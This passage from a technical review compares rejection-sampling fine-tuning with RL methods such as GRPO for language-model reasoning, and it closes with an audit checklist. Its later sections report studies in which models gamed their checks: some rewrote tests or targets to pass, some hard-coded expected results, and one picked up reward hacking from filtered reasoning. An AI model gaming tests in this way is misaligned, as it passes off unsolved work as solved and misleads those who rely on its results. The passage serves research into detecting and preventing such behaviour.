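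A month later, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, made a theoretical case for the similarity. RL was designed for problems in which an agent acts, sees how its surroundings change and acts again. When a language model solves a math problem, the only change is that the text gets longer. The verifier scores only the finished answer, and GRPO gives every token in it equal credit, so the model is in effect choosing a whole answer at once. Under these assumptions, GRPO reduces to SFT on the model's own answers, with positive weights for correct ones and negative weights for wrong ones.

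Samineni and colleagues report that this weighted SFT performs about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. They call the method "filtered iterative SFT", but it trains on wrong answers as well as correct ones, so it isn't rejection-sampling fine-tuning as defined here. Their experiments suggest that much of GRPO is unnecessary, but they don't show that wrong answers can be left out of training.

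### A wider gap when the base model writes all the answers

Neither of those papers tests the form of the method that needs the least compute, in which a frozen model writes all the answers before training starts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared that form with GRPO on a synthetic counting task, using Qwen3-4B-Base. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse their digits and give the lower of the two middle values as the median, which is 652. A program can generate unlimited problems like this and check every answer exactly.

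Chaudhry sorted problems by how often the base model solved them in eight attempts, then built three training sets. The easy set has 100 easy problems, and the mixed set has 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. The curated set has the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved at least once but not every time. For rejection sampling, the base model generated 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on all the distinct correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight problems per step and eight answers per problem. Each method sampled 19,200 answers on the easy set and the same number on the mixed set.

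The test set has 300 new problems, 100 at each difficulty level. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of rejection sampling | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling | – | – | 70.1% |
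| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GRPO's lead over one round (points) | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

After one round of rejection sampling, greedy accuracy was close to the base model's, so GRPO beat both by about the same margin. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of these, the models trained with one round of rejection sampling solved 23.3% to 29.7%, and GRPO with the mixed set solved 58.0%.

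One possible explanation is that few of the training answers were to hard problems. These problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that Chaudhry kept, or 7.5%, and five of the 100 problems supplied none. Chaudhry neither capped the number of answers per problem, as Singh and colleagues and *Zephyrus-R1* did, nor drew more answers for the hard problems. The experiment therefore tests a version of rejection sampling with a known and correctable weakness.

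Choosing better prompts for rejection sampling did not close the gap with GRPO. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so it in effect selects prompts of middling difficulty. If this selection were its main advantage, rejection sampling should do much better on the curated set, where similar prompts were selected in advance. Chaudhry registered that prediction before training, but rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the full mixed set. However, GRPO's selection also changes as the model improves, while the curated set stayed fixed. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical scores rose from under 30% in the first 25 steps to more than 60% in the last 25.

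GRPO still leads on the test set after accounting for the length limit. Chaudhry cut answers off at 4,352 tokens and marked the cut-off answers wrong, which affected the GRPO models more because their answers were longer. Even with every cut-off answer counted in rejection sampling's favor, GRPO leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' answers, too many to support a conclusion. A later check doubled the limit for the models trained with the curated set, and GRPO led there by 11.5 points.

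These results come from one synthetic task and one base model, trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on at most 100 problems. Running the same model on a different machine changed its test score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO's lead is much larger than that, but the 2.7-point loss from the curated set is only slightly larger.

### Why the two results can both be right

The experiments differ most in the age of their samples. Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT makes a few updates and then draws new answers from the improved model. Chaudhry's single round on the mixed set made 1,992 updates, all on answers from the original base model. By the end, those answers no longer reflected the new model's mistakes or the new solutions it could reach.

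Chaudhry partly tested this explanation by running three shorter rounds on the curated set, with 64 answers per problem in each round. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, so older samples seem to account for some of it. But the three-round model also trained on more examples than the single-round one, and the gain isn't much larger than the variation between machines. With only three refreshes, compared with GRPO's 300, the experiment can't show what 300 rounds would have achieved. Chaudhry says the results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues.

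The number of prompts also matters. With 860,000 problems, a model can train on new ones in every iteration. Chaudhry's single-round model trained four times on the same answers to 95 problems, which gives it more opportunity to learn their wording than a general method.

Better tuning is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead. Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of training set, learning rate and number of passes for rejection sampling, but ran GRPO with only one published recipe. This gave rejection sampling the advantage in tuning, although the search was imprecise. Chaudhry scored each combination on only 100 validation problems, and most scores were between 57% and 67%, a range that chance could largely explain.

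Whether a comparison is fair also depends on what it holds equal. On the easy set, both methods drew the same number of answers, but GRPO performed better while training on 12.4 million tokens in 300 updates, against 47.2 million in 6,920 for rejection sampling. On the mixed set, GRPO used more tokens, 23.0 million against 15.9 million. Training time is harder to compare. GRPO took 27.1 GPU-hours on the mixed set and rejection sampling took 7.0, but the rejection-sampling figure excludes sampling time because all the rejection-sampling runs shared one set of answers.

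The two papers also measure success differently. Xiong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Chaudhry's single round looks much better on that measure, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but much of this gain may have little to do with solving problems. A GRPO run that rewarded the model only for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3% while greedy accuracy fell to 63.7%. The same effect could explain some of the large gains that Xiong and colleagues report for every method, which would make the methods look more alike. GRPO still leads in sampled accuracy in Chaudhry's experiment, at 70.1% to 77.1%.

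### How much the wrong answers contribute

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, call negative feedback "indispensable". They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems and tested them on five English mathematics benchmarks. RAFT came close to GRPO on two models, averaging 36.0 against 37.3 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19.0 against 20.1 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised the average from 19.8 to 25.6, while RAFT lowered it to 8.7. Within 20 steps, this model's answers had shrunk to almost nothing. A version of GRPO that ignored below-average answers also left it worse than it started.

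Another possible explanation for the collapse is that RAFT trained on wrong answers. Carrino and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and as they describe it, RAFT keeps the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. If all eight answers are wrong, it trains on a wrong answer in the right format. A weak model fails more prompts, so it gets more of these examples. The absence of penalties can't by itself explain the collapse, because the smallest model's average rose to 22.6 when they ran REINFORCE on the raw rewards, which are never negative. Keeping only correct answers would have been a better test.

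*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of wrong answers because it uses only one round of sampling. Each base model generated eight answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained on only the correct answers, while the paper's method, also called RIFT, trained on all of them, weighting correct answers +1 and wrong ones −0.2.

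Repeatedly penalizing the same wrong answers can ruin a model, so for wrong answers RIFT uses the probability instead of its logarithm, which weakens the penalty as an answer becomes less likely. As written, the formula would barely affect long answers, because their total probability is tiny from the start, so the effect may depend on how the code handles individual tokens.

RIFT beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning in all six comparisons, which covered three Qwen models and two problem sets. The gap was 1.8 to 3.9 points in five comparisons and 11.4 in the sixth. The large gap probably reflects an unusually poor baseline, because rejection sampling improved that 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 3.1 points, compared with 13.4 when it was trained on the other problem set. Training on wrong answers may not fully explain the smaller gaps either, because Liu and colleagues trained RIFT with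 different software and at a fifth of the learning rate they used for rejection sampling. They didn't include GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much of full RL's advantage RIFT recovers.

In a 2025 paper that Chaudhry summarizes, Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@*k* for larger *k*. Penalizing only wrong answers often matched GRPO. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, explains that the probability taken from wrong answers goes to other plausible ones. By contrast, raising the probability of one sampled solution takes probability from every alternative, including correct solutions that the model did not sample. This fits the fall in entropy under RAFT++.

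### Better odds or new abilities

RL might make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or let it solve problems it could not solve before. If RL only improves reliability, the base model's own samples already contain correct solutions, and rejection sampling can select them for fine-tuning.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL gives models new abilities by allowing many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. This held across several model families and benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version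 in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes correct answers more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation from a stronger teacher could widen that range.

A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. For the RL-trained model, they found one for 23 of 25.

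Chaudhry found the same pattern on the first 100 test problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%. A difference of one or two problems isn't evidence that GRPO narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. The test also leaves almost no room to detect an expansion, because the base model failed on only two problems. Passing with 64 attempts is easy, since a model that gets a problem right one time in 20 has a 96% chance of at least one success.

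Although the base model could produce correct answers to nearly every problem, fine-tuning on such answers barely improved its first choice. An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) suggests why selection can be slow. The researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. Some ask for the result of a series of steps, which suits working forward, and others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits working backward.

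One copy of the model learned to work forward, one learned to work backward, and one learned to use either strategy at random. All three scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. After RL on problems with six to nine steps, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model trained on both reached at least 95%. RL had taught it which strategy to use for which problem. Neither single-strategy model learned the other strategy during RL.

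Rejection sampling can teach the same choice, but a rough calculation suggests it could take several rounds. Suppose working forward always solves the first kind of problem, working backward solves it 60% of the time, and the model starts by using each equally often. Among the correct answers, 62.5% work forward. If fine-tuning reproduced that mix exactly, the share would rise to 74% after a second round and pass 95% after six. The shift is gradual because the filter keeps correct answers from both strategies. GRPO also penalizes the failed backward attempts and adjusts the mix hundreds of times. Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't test rejection sampling, so this only illustrates why a few rounds may fall short.

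Their results also complicate the claim that RL adds nothing new. RL made the model better at carrying out its existing strategies on longer problems, but only when the RL problems were harder than the SFT problems. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that scaling RL further and using tasks with many turns of interaction might extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Chaudhry's GRPO runs don't test either possibility, because they lasted only 300 steps and used problems the base model could mostly solve within 64 attempts.

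### One method after the other

*Zephyrus-R1* compares all three options on questions about weather data, which the model answers by writing and running code. The scores below are percentages of full credit on 125 held-out questions, with four attempts at each.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 64.8 |
| Rejection sampling only | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| RL only | 57.2 | 68.7 |
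| Rejection sampling, then RL | 52.1 | 70.8 |

The smaller model gained 10.4 points from rejection sampling and 17.8 from RL, even though the RL run sampled at most 2,816 answers, compared with about 5,700 for rejection sampling. For the larger model, the two methods were only 1.2 points apart.

Running a rejection-sampling round first raised the larger model's score by 2.1 points and lowered the smaller one's by 5.1. This is surprising because developers usually expect a warm-up to matter more for weaker models. Training on its own successes may have made the smaller model's answers less varied and left RL less to explore, which was Meta's objection to heavy SFT before RL in Llama 4, but *Zephyrus-R1* doesn't test this. The project ran each configuration once and chose the best checkpoints using the same 125 questions, so the smaller differences could easily reverse in another run. The results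 still offer some evidence that a model that already succeeds fairly often doesn't need the round before RL.

### Which method forgets less

A common argument for RL is that it damages a model's other abilities less than SFT does. Much of the reasoning behind this argument concerns SFT on text from humans or other models. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the model's own text, so it should disturb the model less than that kind of SFT does.

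Carrino and colleagues' results are consistent with that. After training on GSM8K, they tested their models on the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 59.2 before training, 58.7 after GRPO, 58.2 after RAFT and 55.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the drop from RAFT was much closer to GRPO's than to ordinary fine-tuning's. RAFT changed the other two models' scores by less than a point, even though the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.5 to 14.1. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss serious damage to a model's ability to write out a solution.

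Chaudhry also tested the counting models on GSM8K, which was not part of their training in the experiment. The base model scored 88.0%, the models trained with one round of rejection sampling scored 90.9% to 91.9%, and the GRPO models scored 92.7% to 93.3%, so neither method caused forgetting on this benchmark. The gains aren't clear evidence of better mathematics, since the run that rewarded only a clearly stated answer also reached 93.2%.

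Neither experiment measures the loss of distant skills such as translation or creative writing, and RL doesn't guarantee that a model keeps them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' RL-trained teachers, described in the previous section, lost 11.4 points on mathematics problems unlike those they had trained on. Distance from the starting model is a rough guide to the risk of forgetting. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ moved away faster than GRPO early in training, when it was also learning faster. A useful test would stop both methods at the same accuracy on the trained task, then compare their losses on other tasks. On present evidence, the source of the training text seems to matter more for forgetting than the choice between rejection sampling and RL.

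### When each method makes sense

Full RL is the better choice for raising accuracy when the verifier is fast and reliable and the model sometimes succeeds on the hard prompts. GRPO gained most on hard problems in Chaudhry's experiment, and these conditions make it practical to keep sampling new answers. If the available software makes full RL difficult, sampling new answers every few updates and training only on the successful ones may come close, as it did with RAFT++.

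Rejection sampling has an advantage when scoring is slow, because each round waits for scores only once. For this reason, DeepSeek suggested it as one option for software engineering. A developer could use some of the time saved to sample more answers to hard prompts, which Chaudhry's version most obviously lacked.

The case for using rejection sampling on a weak base model is mixed. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, and 192 attempts have an 85% chance. SFT can then train on each rare success several times, whereas GRPO in Chaudhry's set-up uses each answer once. But rare successes are also the most likely to be lucky guesses, and if there are no successes, neither method has anything to reinforce. Gao and colleagues used trajectories from stronger models in that situation. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Zephyrus-R1*, which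 started at 39.4%, did best with RL alone.

The effect of a noisy reward depends on the kind of error. When a verifier rejects correct answers, rejection sampling only loses some examples, while GRPO trains the model to avoid correct solutions. Chaudhry's first answer checker required an exact format and marked 3,326 correct answers wrong in a set of 49,600. Chaudhry fixed the checker before training. When a scorer accepts bad answers, both methods reinforce them. With rejection sampling, people can inspect the selected answers before training, but during a long RL run the model can keep finding new ways to exploit the same flaw. Random rewards can also do damage. Greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7% in a single GRPO run that used them. Chaudhry didn't run the matching test of fine-tuning on randomly chosen answers.

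Rejection sampling also produces a data set that a developer can reuse. Chaudhry's 27 tuning runs all used the same stored answers. A similar search for GRPO, with 19,200 new answers per run, would have required generating more than half a million. The data can also train a different model later, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did, which can justify a round of rejection sampling even after RL has produced the better policy.

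## How rounds go wrong and how to notice

A reusable data set also passes its faults on to every model trained on it. Many of these faults don't lower the average score, because that score usually comes from the same scorer used to choose the data. A developer has to look for them in other ways.

### Selecting the reward model's mistakes

The top-scoring answer out of *n* tends to be good, but the reward model also tends to overrate it. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 30 scores is then about 2.9 points above average, but half of that excess is error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

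With errors like these, sampling more answers would still help, but less than the scores suggest. With real reward models, sampling more can make the selected answers worse, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then selected the answers with the highest proxy scores and measured their gold scores.

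As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly over-optimization erodes it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and found that it also predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

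PPO followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain. At the same proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO peaked slightly higher. These experiments therefore don't show that selection is safer than RL when the reward model is flawed.

A single round with 10 to 30 answers per prompt may stop well before the gold score peaks, but repeated rounds can go past the peak. If fine-tuning were perfect, two rounds of best-of-30 would have the same effect as one round of best-of-900. The table applies the formula to this ideal case, assuming for illustration that the gold score peaks at *n* = 1,000 and that the reward model never changes.

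| Rounds of best-of-30 | Equivalent *n* | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.4 | 87% |
| 2 | 900 | 5.8 | 100% |
| 3 | 27,000 | 9.2 | 94% |
| 4 | 810,000 | 12.6 | 79% |

Real fine-tuning falls short of this ideal, so the decline would probably come later. Human ratings of ReST's outputs fell similarly after its second Grow step. The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model on answers from the latest policy, as Meta did for Llama 2.

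### How far a larger *n* can go

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then starts to fall, sampling more answers won't raise it again. A developer can therefore look for the best *n* by scoring a modest set of answers with both the reward model and a trusted judge. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses these paired scores to find the turning point.

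That point can come early when a reward model is used outside its area of strength. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at *n* = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

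They address this by penalizing unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at *n* = 512. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than the penalty, with 22.1% at *n* = 512. In a training round, however, penalizing unusual answers could remove rare good solutions that the model would benefit from learning.

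*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, using a regularized form of best-of-*n* whose performance doesn't fall as *n* grows. It also proves that ordinary best-of-*n* is optimal for win rate if the developer chooses *n* well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, it grows roughly as

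√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further selection brings no more real gain. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 22%.

They tested the relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score for each amount of data closely fitted √log *M*, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

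The full version of the theory replaces *M* with *pM*, where *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A reward model may have been trained on many comparisons but few about mathematics, which could explain why Yu and colleagues saw such a steep decline. The total number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to a safe *n* for any one kind of prompt.

All of these experiments selected answers without fine-tuning a model on them, so they measure the quality of a round's training data, not the quality of the resulting model. For both the data and the model, the warning sign is that ratings from the scorer used for selection keep rising while an independent scorer's ratings level off or fall.

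### Correct results reached the wrong way

Verifiers make mistakes too. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many approved solutions were cheats. Each task asks a model to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate program, which the model can't edit, checks the expression against the original puzzle.

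The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those were cheats. The share was low because o4-mini solved nearly all the puzzles and cheated only occasionally, when it couldn't find a solution. If the total was exactly 16,000, roughly a third of the attempts that hadn't solved the puzzle still passed the test. On harder problems, cheats could make up a much larger share of the attempts that pass.

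They then fine-tuned several smaller models on the approved attempts and trained them further with GRPO, using the same flawed test as the reward. Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to cheat within 100 steps and eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles, although it had not learned to cheat when trained by RL alone. Qwen3-8B also eventually cheated most of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates of two smaller models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, stayed below 20%.

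Checking the data would have revealed the problem, though an evaluation straight after fine-tuning would not. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and it solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that an AI monitor judged to be cheats rose from 3% to 38%. There, the model wrote the expected test results into its code instead of changing the tests.

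The training data came from a stronger model, so the experiment is distillation. A model trained on its own samples could cheat more or less often than the stronger model did. Either way, the filter would keep any sample that passes by cheating.

Finding the wrong answers that a verifier approved takes information the verifier didn't use, such as hidden tests, a comparison of files before and after the attempt, or a person who reads the reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the record of an RL run isn't enough to identify them, even if it includes every probability and gradient, because the record would be the same whichever approved answers were correct. The same reasoning applies to a round's table of answers and verdicts. Prompts with low pass rates are the first place to look, because their approved answers are more likely to be lucky guesses.

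### Fewer ways to solve each problem

A round can also reduce variety without approving any bad answers, because it works with a limited sample and the model can't learn a method from a sample that doesn't include it. This can happen even if the filter keeps every correct answer, which in theory leaves the mix of correct methods unchanged. If one correct answer in 20 uses an unusual method, a set of 16 correct answers has a 44% chance of containing no example of it.

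These losses accumulate over rounds. Suppose each round keeps *m* random correct answers per prompt and the new model reproduces their mix exactly. The chance that two answers to the same prompt use different methods is then multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/*m* each round. If each round keeps four answers, that chance falls on average to less than a quarter of its original value after five rounds. A real model would lose variety more slowly if it learned the missing methods from other prompts.

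Earlier evidence supports this. Llama 2 needed higher sampling temperatures after several rounds, RAFT++ improved more slowly as its entropy fell, and Zhu and colleagues found that training only on correct answers lowered pass@*k* for large *k*.

Average accuracy can hide the loss. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and a round changes these rates to 90% and 1%. Average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 45.5%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 74%, because the model has almost stopped solving the harder problem. A fall in pass@*k* matters most if another round or an RL stage follows, since both depend on finding rare successes.

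A developer can estimate pass@*k* from *n* ≥ *k* answers, of which *c* are correct, by calculating how often a random group of *k* would contain at least one correct answer:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With three correct answers out of 64, for example, pass@16 is 58%.

Pass@*k* doesn't count methods, so a model with one reliable approach to each problem would still score well. Counting distinct solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, measures that variety directly. Possible remedies for low variety are to remove near-duplicates, sample more answers to hard prompts, raise the temperature, or add solutions from other models and earlier versions of the same model.

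### Traits that pass through the filter

The failures described so far leave some trace in the selected answers, even if the scorer misses it. Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the design that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a teacher model is told to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on these sequences sometimes adopts the trait, for example by naming cats as its favorite animal, even though the data never mentions it.

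Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It appears when teacher and student share a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + ε*v*, where ε is small. For any prompt, their outputs differ by about ε*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's weights move in the direction ε*J*ᵀ*Jv*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

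*v* · ε*J*ᵀ*Jv* = ε‖*Jv*‖² ≥ 0

so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher or leaves the distance unchanged to first order. The argument covers only small changes and full outputs, not filtered text, and it doesn't predict which traits will carry over. A student with unrelated weights responds differently to the same training, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

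Subliminal learning adds little risk in the simplest round, because the model trains on its own answers and already has any traits they could pass on. The risk is greater when the student starts from an earlier checkpoint than the model that wrote the answers, as in R1. Restarting from the base model removes side effects of RL only if the selected answers don't carry them, and subliminal learning suggests that reading the answers may not reveal whether they do.

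How much this matters for large developers is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation. If so, the risk may be smaller for developers who update the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results can't show whether the effect also occurs without low-rank adaptation.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) tested a setup closer to an ordinary round. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. With a system prompt encouraging it to cheat this way, the model did so 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats with an AI judge and by hand. This left 146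 examples, all with honest final programs.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, the model cheated less than before. When they removed it, the model cheated significantly more than before, on new problems of the same kind.

The reasoning in the examples may explain this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. The filter had checked only the model's final output. Training on these examples without the system prompt taught the model to think about passing the tests even when no one had asked it to.

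The same data also affected other models, so subliminal learning between identical models can't be the whole explanation. Training with the prompt removed raised cheating in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after this training, but every model cheated more than when trained with the prompt. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models. They didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

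Of the two training runs, the one that used the same prompts for sampling and training reduced cheating. The danger came from sampling with an instruction and then removing it before training, as Meta did with its style prompts for Llama 3. Meta used those prompts to get readable code, not cheating, but any side effect of a removed instruction could become part of the model's normal behavior in the same way.

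### What a fixed data set makes easier

Rejection sampling also has safety advantages over full RL, because people can read all or a sample of the training set before the model learns from it. They can log and read the answers in an RL run too, but usually only after the policy has trained on them. Khalifa and colleagues found that removing the cheats once, before training, worked better than any of their remedies during RL.

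Reading a random sample can find faults that are fairly common and visible. If 1.2% of examples are cheats, as in Azarbal and colleagues' data, a sample of 100 has a 70% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 250 has a 95% chance. Samples of these sizes would probably miss a fault in one example out of 10,000. An AI judge can read every example, but in their small data set it missed two or three cheats that a person then found. Neither a person nor an AI judge can remove a trait that isn't visible in the text.

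Selection also limits how far a single round can move the model. Best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as common as it was in the original samples. A harmful answer that the policy gives once in a million draws can make up at most 30 in a million of the best-of-30 answers, however highly the reward model scores it. Full RL has no such fixed limit. It often includes a KL penalty, but in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments the penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance.

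This limit applies to the training data, not to what the model learns from it. Several passes through the same examples can make a pattern more common in the model's outputs than it was in the data. The limit also multiplies with each round, from 30 to 900 to 27,000, and it doesn't cover later stages of training. In the Countdown experiment, a fault in about one example in 80 had almost no visible effect until RL amplified it.

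### An audit for a finished round

1. Score the new model with a scorer that played no part in selection, such as hidden tests or a reward model trained on different comparisons. If only the original scorer reports an improvement, the model has probably learned that scorer's mistakes.
2. Have people read about 250 randomly chosen training examples, including the reasoning, and then some extra ones from prompts with low pass rates. If sampling used a hidden instruction, they should also look for signs of it.
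3. Measure pass@*k* for small and large *k*, and count distinct solutions per prompt. Higher pass@1 with lower pass@64 means that the model has become more reliable on some problems while losing others.
4. Break down both the training data and the results by difficulty. Easy prompts can dominate the data, and a strict filter can remove the hard ones, as Llama 3's code filter did.
5. Compare the new model with the previous version on tasks the round didn't target, and read some of the answers side by side. Meta's researchers noticed Llama 2's lost rhymes by reading its output.
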